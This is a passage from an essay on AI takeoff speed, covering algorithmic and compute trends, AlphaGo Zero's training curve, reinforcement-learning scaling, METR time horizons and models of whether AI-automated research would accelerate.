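Larger training runs alone can't explain a gain of 14 points a year. At the average rate for the Llama families, developers would need about 33 times as much compute every year, but they have increased it only about fivefold a year. Better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of six or seven. Researchers usually estimate effective compute this way, by working out how much compute an old method would have needed to match a new model and crediting the difference to algorithms.

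Ho and colleagues used the same approach and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a full range from no improvement to fiftyfold. The two figures are similar, but they don't independently confirm each other because both depend on the same Llama models. In this kind of calculation, anything else that helped, such as better data or more time to think, also counts as algorithmic progress.

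By an earlier estimate, algorithms for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of this gain by replacing the newer components of a small modern model with older ones and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most individual components saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the change in basic design, made the model 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

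Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind today's language models and largely replaced an older one called the LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high error, but only a 29th to reach a lower one. If this trend holds up to the amount of compute that developers used in 2023, the transformer's advantage grows to a factor of 352. Hoffmann's advice about size and data multiplies that by 3.7, and the improvements that work equally well at any size multiply it by another 2.6. The total is about 3,400, which is much closer to 22,000.

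The exact figure is not very reliable. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the compute used in 2023 was up to a million times that of the runs Gundlach and colleagues used to fit the trend. A small error in the slope would therefore change the result a great deal. The qualitative conclusion is more secure, because the transformer's advantage grew with scale in the experiments themselves.

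Algorithms can therefore appear to improve when nobody is inventing anything. If a developer trains the same kind of transformer every year with more compute, the model seems to become about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM of equal compute, even though its algorithm is no better than last year's. Some of what researchers have called algorithmic progress may be the delayed benefit of more chips.

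This weakens one argument for a fast takeoff, in which AI researchers improve algorithms rapidly on a fixed stock of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two simple models. In the usual model, capability is C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so making algorithms a thousand times better raises capability as much as using a thousand times the compute. At the other extreme, better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. Automating research would then produce a burst of progress that stopped until developers had built more data centers.

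Scale dependence can also make a jump more likely. Developers in 2026 have far more compute than the inventors of the transformer had. If someone found another design whose advantage grew with scale, developers could use it at once on existing chips, where that advantage might be a factor of hundreds. Such a design could look unimpressive in small experiments, so it might be hard to find and its effects hard to foresee. The analysis by Gundlach and colleagues also ends in 2023, before reasoning models, and they cite an estimate that reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about ten times the pretraining compute.

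### The falling price of a given score

The price of using AI has fallen even faster than the compute needed to train it. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. His team looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate that this decline is four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing prices and 18 times as fast as that of lithium battery prices.

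One example is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could do this for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for four hundredths of a cent. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the drop at about 725-fold. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 40-fold in that time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the yearly decline, which range from about threefold to a thousandfold depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

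Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall in price, since a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year. The rest comes from smaller and more efficient models, better software and probably some competition on price. These changes mean a developer can soon run many more copies of a model as good as today's on the same budget, but they don't make the best models more capable. The extra copies would matter a great deal for takeoff if they could do research.

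### How long the inputs can keep growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Most of this growth came from spending, as training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year while the compute each dollar buys rises about 1.5-fold.

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as training compute. The largest training runs must therefore use a growing share of the world's chips or last longer. If the largest run used 3% of the world's AI computing power in one year and that share doubled annually, the largest run five years later would need nearly all of it. Growth in training compute would have to slow before then, unless chip production sped up. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks that present trends can continue through 2030.

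Power and construction limit how quickly developers can respond to a shortage. The largest data centers use almost a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. Building one takes about two years and, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, $38 billion up front.

Money is not yet the tightest constraint on scale. In August 2026 Epoch AI judged from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. It reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Another three years of growth at that rate would bring it to about $2.6 trillion a year, roughly the size of Italy's economy. No company could afford this unless AI earned far more than it does now.

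Data may run short sooner. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI, estimates the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens, some 200 times what Chinchilla was trained on. Because training data should grow with the square root of compute, using all that text would take about 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute. If compute grows fivefold a year from 2022, a training run would reach that level around the end of 2028. Developers who train small models on extra data, to make them cheaper to run, would reach the limit earlier. To stretch the supply, developers can reuse text or have models generate more, and training on problems with checkable answers needs less human writing. At 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute, the refitted formula puts the error only about 0.02 above the floor, but the floor is uncertain by about 0.03, so the formula can't show how much more improvement pretraining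 could bring.

All these inputs grow too slowly to produce a fast takeoff by themselves. At fivefold annual growth, training compute a little more than doubles in six months, which adds about 3 points on the index at the Llama rate. A takeoff lasting only months would have to come almost entirely from better methods on existing chips.

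## What longer training buys, and how fast systems pass the human range

Developers can train a system for longer as well as make it larger. If learning systems improved much more slowly once they were as good as people, longer training would not take a general AI far towards superintelligence. The board game Go gives the cleanest evidence on whether this slowdown happens, because DeepMind measured a single system's progress from random moves to play far above the best humans.

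### AlphaGo Zero, hour by hour

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains how AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone. Given a board position, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network so that its suggestions more closely match the moves the search found and its estimates more closely match the actual results. The next search uses the improved network, so it finds even better moves.

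DeepMind trained a first version of AlphaGo Zero for three days and a second, with a network twice as deep, for 40 days. The table gives their strength in Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* gives the best human player's rating as about 3,700. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* gives the date on which the second version passed AlphaGo Master.

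| Training time | Version | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | First | Tries greedily to capture stones, like a human beginner |
| 19 hours | First | Understands the basics of strategy |
| 36 hours | First | Passes the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol (3,739) |
| 72 hours | First | Above 4,000; beats that AlphaGo 100–0 |
| 21 days | Second | Passes AlphaGo Master (4,858), which had beaten top professionals 60–0 |
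| 40 days | Second | 5,185; beats AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

Progress slowed at around the level of the best human players. The program went from beginner to champion between 3 and 36 hours of training, which is fewer than four doublings. The next doubling, to 72 hours, added roughly 300 points. But the gains per doubling then stayed about the same. The second version gained another 330 points when its training time nearly doubled from 21 days to 40, though the comparison is rough because the two networks differ in size. At 5,185 points, the program would lose to the best human about once in 5,000 games.

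Human ability could not have caused the slowdown, because AlphaGo Zero never saw a human game. It had probably learned the easiest things first. Human ability is a more plausible limit for a system that learns by imitation, so DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of expert human players. This network was stronger than AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

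Pretraining a language model is also a kind of imitation, so this result is a reason to expect slower progress near human level from pretraining alone. However, AlphaGo Master learned first from human games and then from playing against itself, and it became far better than any person. Developers train language models in the same order, with reinforcement learning after pretraining.

### One system's training and a whole field's progress

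Chess computers took much longer to pass people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a 1957 program rated about 800, the level of a beginner, though the source for this rating is poor. In 2006, 49 years later, the program Rybka reached 2,902, higher than any person's rating through 2020. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, but one match did not show that it was the better player overall.

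Chess programs then kept improving at nearly the same pace. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated them since 1984, when the best program had 1,631 points, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The top rating rose by about 58 points a year until 2006, then by about 47 points a year until 2020, when it reached 3,558.

AlphaGo Zero's 36 hours are the training time of a single method, while the 49 years of computer chess also include the time people spent inventing methods and waiting for faster chips. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman play. AlphaGo Zero did this in a day and a half because DeepMind had by then found a good method and had the chips to run it.

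The history of a field is usually a better guide to takeoff than one system's training curve, since going from general AI to superintelligence would probably require new methods and larger systems. But the training curve matters for safety, because a system can pass through the whole human range during one training run. AlphaGo Zero played like a beginner after three hours of training and better than any person two days later. Developers who try a new method therefore need to test the model during training as well as at the end.

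### Is the human range narrow?

Yudkowsky's point that human brains are all nearly alike also suggests that people occupy a narrow band on the scale of intelligence, even though the difference between a village idiot and Einstein seems enormous to us. If so, an AI that reached the bottom of the human range might need little further development to reach the top. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* explains that the width of this band matters for takeoff because it affects how long we have between AI useful enough to change the economy and AI capable enough to be dangerous.

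AI Impacts has measured how long AI took to cross the human range in several tasks. The table shows its results for chess and Go, along with those from *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), about a strategy video game, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), about recognizing what is in a photograph. "Expert" means better than any person at chess and Go, a high professional level at StarCraft, and the level of a trained person at ImageNet.

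| Task | Years to reach beginner level | Years from beginner to expert | Years of further progress by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 | About 49 | 14 |
| Go | 0 to 19 | Over 30 | 3 |
| StarCraft | About 0 | About 21 | 2 |
| ImageNet | Over 14 | 3 | 5 |

In the three games, AI spent longer inside the human range than below it, the opposite of what we would expect if that range were narrow. AI also took over 30 years to cross the human range in English draughts, according to AI Impacts (2020). Only image recognition fits Yudkowsky's view that the range is narrow. The blog Slate Star Codex called the evidence against his view "overall very convincing".

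I think it is less convincing than that, because a chess beginner isn't comparable to Yudkowsky's village idiot. Every world champion was once a beginner with much the same brain, so the distance from beginner to champion mostly measures what years of practice can do. Yudkowsky's claim is about differences between brains. The data are better evidence about how long AI takes to go from unskilled to expert work, which also matters for takeoff.

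Calendar time can mislead even for that purpose. If computers doubled in speed every two years while chess programs were crossing the human range, computing power grew about 24 million-fold over that period. The training compute of leading language models grows fivefold a year, so it would increase that much in less than 11 years.

The argument from similar brains has its own weakness, which is that similar designs can perform very differently. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their bodies have nearly the same design. Some differences in intelligence may also come from harmful mutations, which are like broken parts in a machine. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but we can't learn from this how hard it would be to build a better one. We therefore can't infer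 much about the speed of AI progress from how much people differ.

### Trading training for thinking

A system can also perform better by thinking for longer. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 when it had five seconds to search before each move, but 3,055, well below the best human, when it played its network's first choice without searching. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training and thinking can replace each other. Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The training method was AlphaZero, a more general version of the one used for AlphaGo Zero.

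On the largest board, a model with ten times the training compute of another could match its play while using about a fifteenth as much compute to think before each move. This trade reached its limit when the better-trained model no longer looked ahead at all, because its thinking compute could not be cut any further.

If a similar rule held for language models, developers could get advance warning by letting today's model think much longer than users normally would. This would show them roughly what a better-trained model might do with a normal amount of thinking. Under the same rule, a better-trained model could do the old work with less computation, so developers could run more copies. The exact ratio almost certainly differs between Hex and AI research, though.

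Each of Jones's training runs followed a rough S-curve, from random play through a steep rise to a plateau. In the steep part, a model with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of games. Jones compares this to a contest in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time. Performance rose smoothly, without the spikes a sudden insight might have caused. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for Connect Four and Pentago.

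The best models in Hex stopped improving when they reached perfect play. A plateau like that comes from the limits of the game and doesn't depend on how well people play it.

### Reinforcement learning in language models

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how the gains from reinforcement learning grow with compute, mainly on mathematics problems. (A GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip.) They found that success on new problems of the same kind follows an S-curve:

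R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R is the share of problems the model solves after C hours of training, R₀ is the share it solved at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the number of hours needed for half the possible gain, and B is how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts out solving 20% of the problems, its ceiling is 60%, M is 10,000 hours and B is 1. After 10,000 hours of training, it solves 40%. Tripling the training time raises that to 50%, a second tripling to 56%, and a third to just under 59%.

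The ceiling depends on how developers train the model. In one experiment, computing the model's last step to more decimal places raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Methods that looked best in short runs sometimes did worse in long ones. Model size matters even more. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that a larger model needed a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to overtake the main model, which had 8 billion parameters. A curve that levels off therefore shows the limit of one model, one method and one set of problems. Developers can change all three, which is how chess programs kept improving for decades.

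Khatri and colleagues also predicted the result of a 100,000-hour run from its first half. This helps with planning, but extends the curve by only a factor of two. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that predictions up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics, but less so in programming and planning. It adds that the plateau typically appears only late in training, beyond the reach of most runs with limited compute. Before then, the results also fit well with a formula that has no ceiling, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of improvement. Developers may therefore not know how much improvement is left until they have paid for most of the training run.

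The compute used for reinforcement learning could grow quickly at first because it started small. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, which was 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. DeepSeek could have increased that about 27-fold before it matched pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between the reasoning models o1 and o3. Two such increases would use up DeepSeek's 27-fold margin, and from then on reinforcement learning compute could grow only about as fast as total training compute.

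### How much data models need

AI systems generally need far more examples than people do. If AlphaGo Zero played at a steady rate, it had played about 2.5 million games by the time it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

Language models need a great deal of text as well. Someone who heard or read 50,000 words every day would take in 365 million words by age 20. Chinchilla trained on roughly a trillion words, nearly 3,000 times as many. This comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn, because they also learn from sight and touch, and the model learned about many more subjects than any 20-year-old.

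A system that needs more data than a person can still learn quickly if the data are quick to produce. AlphaGo Zero needed more games than a person could play in a dozen lifetimes, but it played them in a day and a half. The need for data is a much greater obstacle where each example takes months to collect. If someone found a method that learned from as few examples as people need, AI could suddenly improve at many kinds of work where examples are scarce.

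### Longer tasks and broader tests

The best-known measure of progress on practical tasks is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task, mostly in programming. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, two hours for o3 and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The longest horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but about every 89 days among models released since 2024.

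Even forecasters who follow this work closely have been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and called the forecast much too conservative. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

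Individual horizons are quite uncertain, but the trend is more reliable. In METR's January tests, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks that would take eight hours or more, so METR estimated the times for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

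*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January results, suggested that growth had sped up because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. The doubling time of 3.6 months is a little longer than the 89 days (about 2.9 months) METR reported in January, but METR added much longer tasks between the two estimates, so the difference is not clear evidence of a slowdown.

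The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their results are at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a large rise in 13 months, though professionals still did better on most projects.

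Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% in early 2025 to 74.2% in November 2026. The later score is for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, so the two are not strictly comparable. No single person could answer most of the questions, because they require expert knowledge of so many subjects.

These tests show no general slowdown as AI approaches human level, but they are less informative about progress beyond it. For example, the Remote Labor Index counts a result that is slightly better than the professional's the same as one that is vastly better.

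### Why games may mislead

AlphaGo Zero could learn from every game immediately, because the rules of Go determine who has won, and it always had an opponent of its own strength. A researcher who chooses a new direction may not know for years whether it was a good choice, and even then other researchers may disagree. Reinforcement learning is harder to use for such decisions because they have no quick and reliable score to improve.

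METR's latest tests show this difference. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on models' ability to do work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even though the best models could complete a week's work in programming.

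The rise in the Remote Labor Index suggests that AI is also improving at tasks without automatic checks, since a computer often can't tell whether a design is what a client wanted. But freelance projects come with instructions, and someone else has already decided they are worth doing, so progress on them is weaker evidence that AI will soon be good at choosing what to work on. People could still make those choices and leave a large part of AI research to AI.

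Games can also make progress look harder than it will be elsewhere. AlphaGo Zero had to discover Go strategy for itself, while a language model is trained on much of what people have written. No system can improve on perfect play in Hex, but science and engineering have no known equivalent limit.

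## Whether AI research done by AI would keep speeding up

If AI does most AI research, progress will probably become faster, but it may not keep getting faster. Each improvement gives developers more AI labor but also makes the next improvement harder to find. Bostrom's formula describes these opposing effects in general terms. Economists and AI researchers now use a version that they can compare with data, in which whether progress keeps getting faster depends largely on a single number.

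### The returns to research

In these models, software means better algorithms, better training data, better ways of using a trained model, and anything else that improves AI without adding computing power. Software doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI work. The returns to research, r, are the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is all the work researchers have done so far.

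Suppose researchers have put 1,000 years of work into AI software and r is 1. The next doubling of software takes another 1,000 years of work, and the one after that takes 2,000. A human staff of fixed size would need twice as long for the second doubling. But if AIs do the research, the first doubling also doubles the amount of AI labor, so both doublings take the same time.

In general, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before and has twice as much labor to do it. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

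2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a month.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from one doubling to the next | 11% shorter | None | 35% longer |
| Time for the 10th doubling | 11 days | 1 month | 14 months |
| Time for the 20th doubling | 3 days | 1 month | 24 years |
| Time for the first 20 doublings | 8 months | 20 months | 91 years |

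Twenty doublings make software about a million times better. At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take a little over nine months, so software would become infinitely good unless it reached some limit first. At r = 0.7, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly, until a single doubling takes decades.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a gentler version in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). This version allows for duplicated work and a limited supply of chips for experiments, so doubling the labor does not double the pace. Progress still speeds up only if r is above 1. With Forethought's central values, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last at r = 1.2 and 9% more at r = 0.7.

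### How researchers estimate r

Forethought starts with image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. It then adjusts this figure for a future in which AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
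| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Researchers no longer get more chips for experiments | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers, which made new methods possible | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The first two adjustments almost triple the figure, and the last three cut it by 70%. Most of the five are educated guesses. For example, Forethought doubled r to allow for more capable models, a compromise between a factor of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If Forethought had used 1.7 and left the later adjustments the same, r would have been about 1.0, and progress would neither speed up nor slow down.

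To allow for this uncertainty, Forethought uses a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, and it estimates about a 60% chance that progress would at first accelerate. That probability follows almost directly from the choice of range, because Forethought treats equal percentage changes in r as equally likely, and on that scale 58% of the range lies above 1.

Estimates from other data also fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of 0.83 for chess programs, 1.26 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. The figure for language models is the most relevant, and its range of 1.07 to 3.21 is entirely above 1. But it comes from a period when researchers also had more chips to experiment with every year, so their own work can't account for all the progress.

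### How much progress would fit into a year

To turn r into a forecast, Forethought imagines that a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much labor. Because of duplicated work and the shortage of chips for experiments, Forethought expects software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. It then simulates what happens next, assuming that computing power doesn't grow.

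| Amount of progress at recent rates | Chance it happens within a year | Chance it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years' progress is roughly the difference between GPT-2 and the first model behind ChatGPT. That much progress could happen in one year without any acceleration after the initial speed-up. Forethought assumes that software has provided half of recent progress and more computing power the other half, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of its usual gains. At eight times the old pace, that would take nine months. The 60% figure therefore depends at least as much on the initial speed-up as on r. Ten years' progress in one year would need an average speed-up of 20, which is much harder to reach unless progress accelerates.

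These probabilities assume that AI has already taken over the research. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters, without that assumption, how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

How much AI improves also depends on how far software is from its limits, which must exist because no program could do an expert's work on a pocket calculator. Forethought compares an AI trained with 10^28 calculations to a human brain, which does perhaps 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. AI training could therefore become 10,000 times as efficient by matching human learning. It could probably improve further, because people learn under severe constraints. A brain has about 100 trillion connections but takes in only about a billion moments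 of experience in 30 years, far less data than a language model of that size would get. Forethought estimates that the total possible gain is between a million-fold and 10^16-fold, though much of this range is guesswork.

In the simulations, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero when software can improve no further. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings. In the central case, progress accelerates for a while but slows down long before software reaches that limit.

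### Software, chip design and chip production

AI could also improve the hardware it runs on. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better software, designs better chips, and, with the help of robots, builds and runs chip factories. The table gives Forethought's rough estimates of the chance that each loop would accelerate by itself and of how much it could increase effective compute.

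| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip design | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10^5-fold |

Chip design does well on this measure because each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar, although that research included laboratory work as well as thinking. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in their design raises the returns above 1, as long as raw materials don't become too scarce.

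The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. Forethought estimates a 90% chance that all three loops together would accelerate, but at most a 50% chance for the software loop alone, which is the only one fast enough for a takeoff of a few months. If the software loop didn't accelerate, AI progress might still do so later. Forethought finds it plausible that software would first improve about a thousandfold very quickly and then slow down, and that better chips and more factories would then drive progress more gradually.

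Companies already spend what they earn from AI on better AI, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes. This slower route, through the economy, also depends on how fast factories can make chips.

### Whether experiments would hold AI back

The most common objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whether this need would stop progress from accelerating depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if one can largely replace the other, and complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other. Trucks and drivers are complements, since a company with ten drivers gains nothing from an eleventh truck.

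The elasticity of substitution measures how readily companies replace labor with computing. If it is 2, a 1% fall in the price of computing relative to labor leads companies to use 2% more computing per worker. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, and those with an elasticity below 1 are complements. At zero, companies need the two inputs in fixed proportions.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from wages, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got opposite answers from two models:

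- In the first model, research depends on the total amount of computing. The elasticity is 2.58, so researchers can easily replace computing with thought.
- In the second, research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the leading models, which become more expensive as those models grow. The elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labor and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

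If the second model is right, a million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon be limited by how many experiments those chips could run. Software progress could then accelerate without limit only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that human researchers could have started the same runaway acceleration without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible.

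Whitfill and Wu's data can't show which model is right. They had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could badly distort the second estimate. A different ratio wouldn't be a problem if it stayed constant, but it may well have changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

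People who expect a software explosion reply that AI could choose its experiments better and run smaller ones. Forethought reports that AI researchers interviewed for another forecast thought they would make progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, add that experiments need less computing power as algorithms improve. This helps if researchers can keep learning from the same small experiments, but not if they must keep testing ideas at full scale, because a full-scale run uses the same chips however good the algorithm is.

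The history of the field offers a stronger reply. Chips have become far more plentiful, but leading models have grown too, so researchers probably can't run many more full-scale experiments than before. Software has still kept improving quickly. But researchers did get many more chips for small and medium-sized experiments, and that supply would stop growing in a software explosion. The shortage of chips would almost certainly make AI researchers less productive than we would expect from their number, but nobody has shown that it would prevent acceleration.

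### Retraining and the length of a cycle

Like Bostrom's formula, the simple formula for r ignores the time it takes to train each new model, which Forethought puts at about three months for a leading one. This delay matters a lot when growth is explosive. Suppose r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a month. After nine months, the formula puts software at about 29 billion times its starting level, because its result becomes infinite soon afterwards. If the AIs begin at the same pace but developers can replace them with better ones only every three months, software reaches 53 times its starting level after nine months. Progress still accelerates, with gains of 3.2-fold, 3.7-fold and 4.5-fold in the three cycles.

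Developers could shorten the cycle by using some of their gains to train faster. If software became 100 times as efficient, they could cut a training run from 90 days to nine and still use ten times as much effective compute as before. They could also improve a model without pretraining it again. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, often takes only days. Forethought simulated developers using part of their gains to shorten training runs, and its broad conclusions stayed the same.

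*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* works out how quickly the cycles would have to shrink for growth to become infinite in a finite time. If the first cycle took a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time would still grow without limit, so growth would never become infinite, however large each gain was. If each cycle took half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example, even equal gains in every cycle would be enough. A falling doubling time doesn't show that growth will become infinite in a finite time, because software can also double ever faster when cycles stay the same length but each brings a larger gain.

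This conflicts with Tadepalli's model, in which any lasting acceleration leads to infinity in a finite time. The result comes from Tadepalli's type of equation, which has no cycles. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is more realistic on this point, since training and testing a new model surely takes some minimum time. But a minimum time rules out only the most extreme outcomes. A 53-fold improvement in nine months would still leave developers very little time to find and fix faults.

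### Harder ideas and the work left for people

The growing difficulty of finding ideas is already part of r, but r is an average over many kinds of research. AI may use up the gains in the kinds it does best and then have to wait for progress in the others. For example, suppose two necessary steps in training cost the same. If AI makes one almost free but can't improve the other, the total cost only halves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this kind of temporary speedup a growth spurt. At first, it could look exactly like the start of an explosion.

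METR found a similar pattern when it tested AI agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human labor cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The test covered only one task and the models of mid-2026, and better models may find improvements these agents missed. But the result suggests that running an AI for longer is a poor substitute for making it more capable.

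Tadepalli makes a related objection to the r model, which treats extra copies of an AI as equivalent to greater ability. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work a given number of chips can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do will hold up research. Improving only capability spreads a fixed amount of AI labor over more tasks.

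The remaining human work limits research output less if progress on other tasks can make up for it. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the tasks. If no task can make up for another, unlimited AI labor could increase research output at most tenfold. With the moderate substitution between tasks in Tadepalli's central case, the limit would be about 370-fold.

An explosion requires the returns on both capability and efficiency to exceed 1. Tadepalli's estimate for capability is 3.45. He bases it on METR's time horizon and assumes that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. His estimate for efficiency is only 1.07, because AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the research staff of leading companies has grown almost as fast, by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

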